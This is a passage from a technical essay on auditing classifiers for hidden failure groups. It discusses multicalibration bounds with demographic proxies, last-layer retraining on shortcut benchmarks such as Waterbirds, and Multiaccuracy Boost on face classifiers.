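The condition is demanding because the auditor must locate the group and also track the label inside it. In the toy example, the signed function for the whole failure group is S − C. A linear auditor with access to both features matches it exactly, so τ is zero and the misclassified fraction is at most 2α/0.05, or 40α. That bound is 4% at α = 0.001 but 40% at α = 0.01.

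If only S is available, the closest auditor is zero everywhere. Then τ equals the group's share, 0.05, and the bound on the misclassified fraction is above 2, so it gives no protection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit in their conclusion, saying that an auditor cannot identify mistakes that are too complicated for the information or computing power it has.

If a group contains only one label, as with waterbirds on land, tracking the label is the same as tracking membership, so τ is the proxy's error rate. The proposition then gives twice the bound from the plain error rate, because a prediction can be wrong while being off by only 1/2. For these 56 waterbirds, it guarantees something only if α and the proxy's error rate sum to less than 0.0058.

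### Experiments with hidden race and sex

Bharti and colleagues tested their bounds on three datasets. Two came from the 2018 American Community Survey for California, with about 200,000 people. In ACSIncome, the task is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000, and they withheld race. In ACSPublicCoverage, the task is to predict whether someone on a low income has public health insurance, and they withheld sex. The proxies were random forests trained on separate data that included the withheld attribute.

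The third dataset, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The experimenters withheld race and sex and trained a neural network to infer both from the images.

In each case, the experimenters computed the upper bound on the worst multicalibration violation over all the true groups, ran a correction loop on the proxy groups, and computed the bound again. The figures below are for decision trees. Because the experimenters had the hidden attributes, they could check the true violations, which lay under the bounds.

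| Dataset | Withheld | Largest proxy error in the main results | Upper bound before | Upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Race | 0.122 (white women) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Sex | 0.079 (women) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| CheXpert | Race and sex | 0.092 (white patients) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Correction can reduce the MSE and the violation on the proxy groups, but not the proxy's error rate, because the analyst has no data for improving the proxy. The proxy's errors probably account for most of what remains in the last column.

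The improvement was also specific to decision trees, which were badly calibrated on some proxy groups before correction. On CheXpert, a logistic regression and a network trained directly on the X-rays started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12 and violations of only about 0.03 on the proxy groups, so there was little to correct. Much of the gain for the trees may therefore have come from repairing ordinary miscalibration.

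These certificates protect small groups less than they appear to. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that scans of Black patients make up 7.3% of the CheXpert sample. The violation for Black patients could therefore never exceed 0.073, so a certificate of 0.13 for all groups together gives them no additional protection.

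The proxy for these patients has an error rate of 0.039, compared with 0.073 for a proxy that places nobody in the group. Even with no violation on the proxy group, the limit based on the plain error rate allows an average error of up to 0.54 among these patients. For Black women, who appear in 3.6% of the scans, the proxy's error rate is 0.020 and the limit is 0.56. For women as a whole, who appear in 41%, the limit is about 0.07. The square-root term would lower these limits only if the model's MSE were below the proxy's error rate.

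### Why a lost causal feature is harder to replace

Demographic proxies are often accurate because many recorded features correlate with race, sex or age, as surname and address do with race. In ACSPublicCoverage, one remaining column recorded whether a person had given birth in the past 12 months, which is a good clue to sex. Glocker and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks recognised patients' race from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists cannot do or have not learned to do.

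These traces remain in networks trained for other purposes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays and found substantial information about age, race and sex in the layer just before the output. An auditor may not need an explicit proxy. Kim and colleagues used real health records with artificial disease labels and withheld sex and age from both the model and the auditor. Correction still lowered the error rate for older women from 36.8% to 26.5%.

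A layer that has discarded the causal feature and kept only the shortcut has no such redundancy. Usually, no developer has labelled examples of the failure group, as one did for race and sex, because nobody has recorded which cases belong to it.

Proxies for race and proxies for a discarded causal feature also differ in which cases they get wrong. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the proxy's mistakes fall on the cases where the model's errors are largest. If they fall elsewhere, the true violation can be far below the bound. A surname-based proxy misclassifies people whose surnames are unusual for their race, and a lender's model may be no worse for them than for anyone else. When a causal feature has been discarded, the proxy and the model go wrong on the same cases because both lack that feature.

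Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, give a condition that separates these situations. They call a proxy perfect if it reproduces each classifier's error rate within the true group. They show that the probability of group membership given the features is a perfect proxy if group and label are independent given the features, which Dai and colleagues also assume. This independence always holds if the features determine either the group or the label. Full Waterbirds photographs satisfy it because the image determines the type of bird, which is the label, although learning the proxy might take an impractical amount of data.

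The shortcut alone does not satisfy this condition. In the toy example, using the probability of membership given S as the proxy for the group with S = 1 and C = 0 gives an estimated error rate of 5%, although the classifier misclassifies every member of the group.

One could instead train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong, and use its output as the proxy. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that this is no easier than auditing. If the second model predicts the first model's losses better than the first model's own estimate does, the first model violates a form of multicalibration, and any such violation can be used to build a second model that does this. In the toy example, the first model's own estimate of its squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for every case, and no function of S can improve on it.

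## Do networks that rely on a shortcut still encode the causal feature?

Networks that rely on a shortcut usually still encode the causal feature, at least in part. On the standard benchmarks, researchers have recovered the causal feature from a network's last layers even when the network misclassifies much of the failure group. A representation that keeps only the shortcut, like the one in the toy example, is therefore an extreme case. But the researchers used data that an auditor would not have, and how much of the feature they recovered depended on the dataset, pretraining and label noise.

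Two earlier studies from 2020, both described by Kirichenko and colleagues, suggested the opposite. Shah and colleagues reported "extreme simplicity bias", in which networks relied entirely on a simple feature and ignored a complex one that predicted the label just as well or better. Hermann and Lampinen used synthetic data and found that networks sometimes failed to represent predictive features. An auditor working from φ(x) depends on which features the network represents, which Hermann and Lampinen measured, whereas Shah and colleagues measured which features it uses.

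### Taking the background away

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and on a version with every bird on a plain grey background. They tested the networks on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group.

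| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the third row, the training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, so training did not penalise a network for using the background alone. The network misclassified most of its worst group, but with the background removed it did nearly as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds. The result was similar when the label was the background and the bird was the shortcut. A network trained with a perfect correlation between the two had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without birds.

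Kirichenko and colleagues also found that on Waterbirds, a network's logit (the score it converts into a probability) for a full image is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. For a gull in a bamboo forest, the network therefore computes evidence for both answers, and the evidence from the background can be stronger.

### Retraining only the last layer

A blank background is an unusual input, and a network may treat it as evidence. A more direct test is to fit a new classifier on the network's representation, a method called last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting.

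1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer, keep the others fixed, and compute φ(x) for a set of labelled cases.
3. Balance that set, so that every combination of label and shortcut has the same number of cases.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from φ(x).

The shortcut carries no information about the label in the balanced set, so the new layer can succeed only by using other features. Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to four benchmarks, including CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic online comments and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. They also tried it on networks trained without any examples from the minority groups.

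| Dataset | Worst group, original network | After retraining | Worst group, trained without minority groups | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The results look weaker on the two text datasets, but these tasks are hard for every method. Even Group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training to reduce the loss on the worst group, reached only 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments.

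How heavily a network relies on a shortcut is a poor guide to what it encodes. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterward. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to investigate why group DRO does better than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After retraining, group DRO scored 90% and ordinary training 91.1%, so group DRO's advantage had come from how the last layer weighted the features. Across six datasets, including one of chest X-rays and one of satellite images, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after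 retraining.

### When the correlation is perfect

Waterbirds networks are normally pretrained on other photographs. To test networks without this pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNet-20 networks from random weights on Dominoes, a set of images with two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST and serves as the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to learn. It shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or a truck from CIFAR-10.

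When the two halves were perfectly correlated, the networks used only the digit on top. Worst-group accuracy was 0%, consistent with Shah and colleagues. A logistic regression fitted on group-balanced data still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed digits or clothes. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the regression recovered all three kinds of image almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

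Cars and trucks under a perfect correlation were the exception. For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then tried to decode the bottom half of the image from those networks. Decoding accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing would get 50%. Decoding from the real Dominoes networks at a perfect correlation was clearly more accurate only for digits, at 99%. For vehicles the accuracy was about the same, so the network had apparently learned little about them.

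The result for clothes shows that decoding a feature from a network doesn't prove that the network learned it from its task. A network trained only to tell 0 from 1 has features that happen to separate coats from dresses. Any information in φ(x) can help an auditor, wherever it came from. But its origin matters for predicting which networks will have it, because general-purpose visual features may separate coats from dresses but can't be expected to separate benign from malignant tumours.

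The loss is more gradual on a coloured version of MNIST, where the label is one of five pairs of digits and each pair usually appears in its own colour.

| How often colour matches the label in training | Worst group, original network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained with no link between colour and label reached 94.5% accuracy. When colour and label were perfectly correlated, the representation had therefore lost some information about the digit, but it still supported accuracy far above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels.

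### How much comes from pretraining

The usual Waterbirds network is pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two stages.

| Source of the representation | Waterbirds, worst group after retraining | CelebA, worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then fine-tuning on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
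| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Networks trained on Waterbirds get most of what they encode about birds from ImageNet pretraining. Without pretraining, the original network classified only 6.9% of its worst group correctly, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has more than thirty times as many training images, a network trained from scratch encoded hair colour nearly as well as a pretrained one. The finding that networks retain the causal feature therefore holds without pretraining on CelebA, but depends largely on pretraining on Waterbirds.

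The balanced data alone could not have taught the network much about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds set, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected how well they could decode the causal feature, while strong regularisation had little effect on most benchmarks. With ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Their best worst-group accuracy was 50% on a satellite dataset, where the task is to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in different regions of the world. Satellite images look little like ImageNet photographs, so pretraining helps less.

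### When the causal feature is noisier than the shortcut

In Waterbirds and Dominoes, the causal feature determines the label exactly. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) studies what happens when it does not. Its theory concerns a two-layer linear network, and a version with one number per feature shows the main idea.

Let the outcome y equal a causal signal c plus noise with variance η<sub>c</sub>². In training, the shortcut s equals y plus noise with variance η<sub>s</sub>². If the network predicts αc + (1 − α)s, its error is a mixture of the two noises, and the mean squared error is smallest when

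$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

The network thus gives less weight to whichever feature is noisier. Now suppose that the representation keeps only this weighted sum, and that the shortcut breaks, so that s is pure noise. A retrained last layer has to divide the sum by α to recover c at full strength, which also amplifies the noise from s. The mean squared error becomes

$$\eta_c^2+\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)^2\eta_s^2=\eta_c^2\Big(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\Big).$$

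The error is 1.25 times the best possible when the causal noise is 0.01 and the shortcut noise is 0.04, and 5 times when the two values are swapped. Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor is an upper limit after long training when the causal feature is less noisy than the shortcut. When the causal feature is noisier, they prove a lower limit on the error that can also grow with the ratio of the two noises.

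They tested this by flipping labels at random and comparing each fine-tuned representation with the ImageNet one it started from. On Dominoes, fine-tuning raised decoding accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points when the causal feature was less noisy than the shortcut, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the causal feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background mismatches the bird 5% of the time, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% of labels flipped. Fine-tuning began to lower this accuracy when 6% of labels were flipped, just above the background's 5% noise.

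The CelebA results fit the theory less well. Fine-tuning still helped slightly with 10% of labels flipped, although the shortcut's noise was only 6%. Noise also did limited damage on Waterbirds, where worst-group decoding accuracy was still 87.6% at the highest noise level. When the causal feature has no noise, α is 1 and the theory predicts that the network will ignore the shortcut entirely, but real networks trained on Waterbirds use the background heavily. The theory may therefore be a better guide to when a representation loses the causal feature than to why a network relies on a shortcut.

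The condition is still a reason for caution in applications outside the benchmarks. A borrower's finances never determine repayment exactly, and an X-ray may leave a diagnosis uncertain, but an incidental mark in the data can match the recorded label very closely.

### Skin lesions and mixed neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant case does. They digitally added patches to malignant images to test that combination.

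| Group | Original network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The improvement after retraining may not come entirely from recovering the lesion's features. The original network did as well on malignant lesions with patches as on those without, although a network that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse on those with patches. Benign cases also outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in the original training data but not in the balanced set, so part of the change may be a general shift towards predicting malignancy. That would explain the modest drop in accuracy on benign lesions without patches. The new layer may also have learned to tell added patches from real ones, which could explain the very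 high accuracy on both groups with patches.

Single neurons, the individual numbers that make up φ(x), provide more useful evidence. Le and colleagues used activation maps, which show the parts of an image to which a neuron responds. Some neurons responded only to the lesion, and others only to patches or image edges. A third, mixed kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero but kept some of these mixed neurons.

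Mixed neurons would be a problem for an auditor, because they carry information about the lesion except where the shortcut is present. A decoder could then do well on average and still lose accuracy on part of the failure group. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets.

### Where the network loses the causal feature

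Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage from a shortcut. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last of which is the final linear classifier. They then trained the early blocks on data with a shortcut and the later blocks on clean data, where the shortcut predicts nothing. They trained all the blocks at the same time so that the later ones could adapt to the early ones. If such a network makes more errors on clean test images than a network trained wholly on clean data, the early blocks have lost something that the later ones could not recover. They call this core feature forgetting.

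The table gives their results for a pretrained ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds in which 127 of every 128 training images had a background chosen to match the bird. The two middle error rates follow from the shares they report.

| Blocks trained on data with the shortcut | Share of the added error | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.1% |
| First four | 5% | 2.9% |
| All except the final classifier | 33% | 7.5% |
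| All six | 100% | 18.2% |

The first four blocks cause almost no forgetting. Most of it occurs in the final classifier, which accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the pretrained networks and datasets with the strongest shortcuts. The classifier's forgetting comes from bad weights, because the layer below still contains the information. This agrees with the results of last-layer retraining.

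The remaining 12% to 33% is lost from the representation. In the ResNet-18 example, even with a final classifier trained on clean data, the network makes more than three times as many errors as one trained entirely on clean data. The loss is greater without pretraining. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Waterbirds, the same calculation gives an error of about 17% with a final classifier trained on clean data, compared with 7% for a network trained entirely on clean data and 37% for one trained entirely on data with the shortcut.

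An auditor could avoid much of this loss by working from an earlier layer. But the 2.9% in the table comes from a network whose last two blocks learned from clean data, so an auditor working from the fourth block's output would need a class of functions about as rich as those two blocks, and enough data to search it. The choice of layer also depends on the shortcut. Networks encoded a watermark added to the corner of an image in earlier blocks than a person's sex in CelebA. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods aimed at particular layers should be specific to the dataset and the type of network.

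### Two explanations from training

According to the theory of neural collapse, a network's last-layer representations of all training cases with the same label converge on a single vector. If that happened on Waterbirds, an auditor using only the last layer could not tell the training images of waterbirds on land from those of waterbirds on water.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suspected that collapse might explain why networks misclassify minority groups and why retraining on fresh data helps. They measured the spread of representations within each class relative to the distance between the class averages, using ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on the two text datasets. This measure falls to zero under full collapse. After an early drop, it stayed roughly constant, even when they trained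 for more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten. On these benchmarks, collapse does not explain the failures, and last-layer representations still differ between cases with the same label.

A second line of work explains why a network can encode the causal feature and still give it little weight. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel splits into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. In the simplest case, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks as e<sup>−ηλt</sup>, where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

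Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for linear networks on data that form clusters. Patterns that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, and a shortcut creates large clusters, such as the landbirds on land. These patterns also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster that makes up a share π of the data has size

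$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi},$$

where σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.024, about thirteen times less. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The imbalance therefore comes from the combination of unequal clusters and scattered data, and the weight on the small cluster never falls to zero.

Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labels align with the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut label aligned more closely than the true label. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the match between the two is unsurprising. The experiment did not test whether the true label could be decoded.

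The dominant feature may change over a long training run. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits picked up the colour quickly and that the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, and training on smaller batches weakened it. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds results fit this change over time, since worst-group accuracy was far lower after one pass through the data than after full training.

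### Decodable and auditable

Training on group-balanced data helped the last-layer decoders, because in that data the shortcut does not predict the label and the label identifies the causal feature. An auditor instead has to find the causal feature from the predictor's errors on source data, where the shortcut rarely fails.

How much retraining the last layer helps depends heavily on the balance of the held-out data. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1, separately for the data used to train the network and the held-out data used to retrain its last layer. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When they kept the benchmarks' normal proportions and did not balance the classes, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it about the same. The representation was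 as informative as before, but a new last layer fitted on the same kind of data learned to rely on the shortcut again.

The toy example shows that this can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose φ(x) contains the shortcut S and a readout D of the causal feature, and D is right 90% of the time whatever the value of S. On balanced data, a decoder that uses D is 90% accurate in every group. On source data, where S agrees with the label 95% of the time, the best possible predictions are as follows.

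| Shortcut S | Readout D | Share of population | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.994 |

These predictions are multicalibrated over every function of S and D, with a tolerance of zero, so an auditor working from φ(x) has nothing left to correct. Yet they fall on the shortcut's side of 1/2 in every row, so the predictor still misclassifies the whole failure group. The audit does make most errors less confident. When the readout is right, the prediction for a waterbird on land rises from 0.05 to 0.32. It would pass 1/2 only if the readout were more reliable than the shortcut, which is close to Ye and colleagues' condition for learning the causal feature.

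The largest violation that any yes-or-no auditor can find in a single level set of the original predictor, which uses only S, is 0.07 × 0.27, or about 0.019. An audit with a tolerance of 0.02 would therefore pass that predictor unchanged.

Real Waterbirds networks are near this boundary. Suppose the readout is right for 93% of the birds in each group, roughly the worst-group accuracy after retraining. Given the training frequencies, a landbird on water that the readout identifies correctly should get a 0.30 probability of being a waterbird, which is below 1/2 and so gives the correct label. A waterbird on land that the readout identifies correctly should get only 0.18, which gives the wrong label, because 98.4% of the training images with land backgrounds show landbirds. A real representation provides evidence of varying strength, so an unusually clear photograph could still outweigh the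 background.

Finite data make the task harder. Hill and colleagues held out a fifth of the Waterbirds training data, which would include about 11 waterbirds on land and about 37 landbirds on water. The layer whose spread they measured has 100,352 numbers per image, and an auditor would have to find the right combination of them from those few examples.

Giving failures more weight can partly make up for the lack of balanced data. Hill and colleagues analyse a method that retrains the last layer with extra weight on cases where the original network gave the correct label a low probability. They attribute the method's success to the better balance that results.

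But a reweighted classifier is no longer calibrated on the source data and can be less accurate there. In the toy example, relying on D alone lowers accuracy on source data from 95% to 90%. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on balanced Waterbirds images, average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. An auditor that checks calibration on source data would count the retraining as a loss, even though it raised accuracy on the worst group by 18 points.

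## What happened when auditors were built on a classifier's own layers?

Kim and colleagues tested auditors that used a face classifier's own layers. These auditors corrected most of the classifier's errors on the group it classified least accurately, and did almost as well as auditors that used a separately trained network. This is the most direct evidence on whether a network's representation can be used to find the network's own failures. But the test set included only about 88 people from that group, the audit data were balanced, and the experiment did not involve a known shortcut.

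### The classifier and the auditor

Kim and colleagues trained an Inception-ResNet, a standard image network, to label faces as male or female, using more than 200,000 photographs from CelebA. It was right on 98.4% of CelebA test images but did worse on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a has a similar mix of people to CelebA. PPB comes from Gender Shades, an earlier study of commercial face classifiers, and is roughly balanced by sex and skin tone. On PPB, the classifier got 39.8% of dark-skinned women wrong and 1.0% of dark-skinned men.

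The auditor was a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its input was a vector computed from each photograph, and it did not receive anyone's race or skin tone. Kim and colleagues compared three sources for this vector: the classifier's last layer, the layer before it, and a variational autoencoder, which is a separate network trained without labels to compress and reconstruct CelebA images.

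Instead of the residual, this auditor tried to predict

$$\frac{1}{1-f(x)-y},$$

which equals 1/(1 − f) for a negative case and −1/f for a positive one. A negative case with a prediction of 0.95 has a target of 20, whereas a negative case with a prediction of 0.05 has a target of about 1. The auditor therefore concentrates on confident errors, although Kim and colleagues damped targets larger than 10 to limit the effect of outliers.

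Shortcuts tend to produce confident errors, but this target still cannot reveal a group that the representation no longer encodes. In the toy example, 95% of the cases with S = 1 have a target of −1/0.95 and 5% have a target of 1/0.05. The average is −1 + 1 = 0, so there is nothing for a function of S to fit.

### The correction loop

The full procedure, Multiaccuracy Boost, repeats four steps.

1. Divide the cases into those to which the original classifier gave a probability above 1/2 and those to which it did not.
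2. Fit an auditor h on labelled cases three times, once on everyone and once on each part.
3. Take the auditor whose output, multiplied by f − y, has the largest average. Stop if that average is at most α.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds f/(1 − f) of every case in that auditor's part by e<sup>−ηh(x)</sup>, where η is the step size.

The division in step 1 is a coarse version of level sets. In the toy example it would separate S = 1 from S = 0 exactly, which is enough for a linear auditor. Confident errors can take several rounds to correct because the updates work with odds, and raising a prediction from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies its odds by 19. The loop stopped after five rounds on PPB and seven on LFW+a.

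Kim and colleagues also prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee. If the auditors cover a group, the final error rate on that group is at most three times the original rate, plus a term that depends on the tolerance and the group's size.

### Three representations compared

The table gives error rates on test images. For comparison, the last row gives the error rates after Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier's last two layers on the audit data instead of using an auditor.

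| Correction | PPB, dark-skinned women | PPB, everyone | LFW+a, black women | LFW+a, all women | LFW+a, all men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 9.9% | 20.4% | 23.1% | 0.7% |
| Auditor on autoencoder | 12.5% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Auditor on last layer | 13.6% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| Auditor on second-to-last layer | 17.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 12.6% | 2.4% |
| Retraining last two layers | 6.8% | 2.2% | 11.6% | 11.2% | 1.9% |

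Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder gave the best results and that the classifier's own layers were competitive. They suggest that the autoencoder preserves details such as skin colour, which a network trained only to tell men from women is less likely to keep. If so, this is a mild case of a representation losing information that an auditor needs.

The PPB figures are weak evidence for this explanation because the three corrected results differ by at most four people. The test set has 415 people, and the percentages fit a group of 88 dark-skinned women. The original classifier misclassified 35 of them. After correction, the number was 11 with the autoencoder, 12 with the last layer and 15 with the second-to-last layer.

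All three versions were tested on the same 88 women, so comparing any two depends on the women whom one got right and the other got wrong. The best case for the autoencoder is that its 11 errors were all among the second-to-last layer's 15. The two versions would then differ on four women, all of whom the autoencoder got right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as four to none would still occur one time in eight.

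The totals for all 185 women in the PPB test set are 12 errors against 18. A six-to-none split would happen by chance only 3% of the time, but if even one woman's result changed in the opposite direction, making the split seven to one, the figure would be 7%.

LFW+a is larger, with 6,880 test images, but its results do not clearly favour the autoencoder either. For black women, the percentages are consistent with 12 errors out of 147 with the autoencoder and 13 with each of the classifier's layers. Compared with the last layer, the autoencoder gave roughly 33 fewer errors on women overall but roughly 33 more on men.

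An apparent mistake in the overall error rates for LFW+a hides this trade-off. Kim and colleagues report 4.1% for the autoencoder, 4.9% for the last layer and 4.5% for the second-to-last layer. But women make up 21% of these images, so the autoencoder's error rates of 11.3% for women and 3.2% for men average to 4.9%, not the reported 4.1%. The same calculation reproduces the reported figures for both classifier layers. If the figures for women and men are correct, the second-to-last layer had the lowest overall error.

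Which of the two internal layers did better for women also depended on the dataset, with the last layer ahead on PPB and the second-to-last ahead on LFW+a. I therefore read the comparison as showing that all three representations supported a large correction, not as ranking them.

### Did the auditor find a hidden group?

A group's error rate can fall without the auditor having identified the group. On LFW+a, the original classifier did slightly better on black women than on other women, whose error rate was 23.4%. It did poorly on women in general, and "woman" is one of the two labels. An auditor could therefore lower the error rate for black women by recognising women better, or just by moving predictions towards "woman".

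Much of the LFW+a correction looks like the second of these. With the autoencoder, errors on women fell by about 170 and errors on men rose by about 135. On PPB, errors on women fell by 28 and errors on men rose by only three.

Kim and colleagues looked at the PPB photographs with the largest auditor scores, ignoring sign. In the first round, these showed both light-skinned and dark-skinned women. In the second, after one correction, they all showed dark-skinned women. This suggests that the auditor narrowed its focus to that group, though the evidence is only a handful of images.

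The photographs with the smallest scores in the first round were all of men in suits. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats a suit as strong evidence that a person is a man. If so, the suit would be a shortcut, and its failure group would include women in suits. Kim and colleagues did not test the classifier or the auditor on women in suits.

PPB's balance also made the audit easier. Dark-skinned women make up about 21% of it, so an audit set of 855 people would contain around 180 of them. The prediction for each misclassified woman is off by at least 1/2, and all the errors have the same sign, so the violation on the group would be at least 0.21 × 0.398 × 0.5, or about 0.04. In LFW+a, black women make up 2.1% of the images, so an audit set of 855 people with that mix would contain about 18 of them. The violation could not exceed 0.021 even if the classifier were confidently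 wrong about every one.

Retraining provides better evidence that the classifier held useful information. On PPB, it left six errors among the 88 women, compared with 11 for the best auditor. The new layers used features that the classifier had already computed, so those features supported a better correction than the ridge auditors made. However, Kim and colleagues found that auditing overtook retraining as they shrank the audit set.

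### Auditing by predicting the loss

Gollakota and colleagues generalize this kind of audit to what they call representation-aware multicalibration, where the auditor may use the prediction, the input and some representation of the input. They call a representation internal if the predictor computes it on the way to its output, and external otherwise.

An internal representation adds no information to the input, so it can only make a feature easier to compute. An external one might add information, such as a doctor's observations. The autoencoder is external under this definition, but it works from the same photograph, so it can help only by keeping information that the classifier's layers have lost or simplifying information they have obscured.

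Some networks have a second output, or head, that predicts the network's loss from its last few layers. If the head predicts this loss clearly better than the network's own estimate does, the network violates representation-aware multicalibration, because of the link between loss prediction and auditing described earlier.

The form of the head affects whether it can detect a shortcut's failures. Suppose the layer in the toy example contains both C and S. The squared error is 0.0025 when they agree and 0.9025 when they disagree, so the loss follows the exclusive-or of C and S. A linear head cannot predict this loss better than a constant guess, but a linear auditor trained on the signed error would find a violation of 0.0475 from the same layer. A loss head's failure to find anything is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks useful information.

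Gollakota and colleagues tested their theory on tables of credit and bank-marketing data. Loss predictors did better where the original model was less multicalibrated, as the theory predicts. All of these predictors used only the input features and the original model's prediction, so the experiments did not test internal layers.

### Cutting a representation into cells

The face experiment measured how far an audit reduces errors. A stronger goal is to give every case its true probability. *Scaffolding Sets* (Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proves that calibration on groups taken from a representation can achieve this under certain conditions. The method uses only a representation ĥ(x), a list of r numbers, and not the classifier's output.

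1. Sort the cases by the first number and cut them into B slices of equal size. Cut each slice into B parts by the second number, and so on. This produces B<sup>r</sup> cells.
2. On fresh labelled data, find the fraction of positive cases in each cell, and predict that fraction for every case in it.

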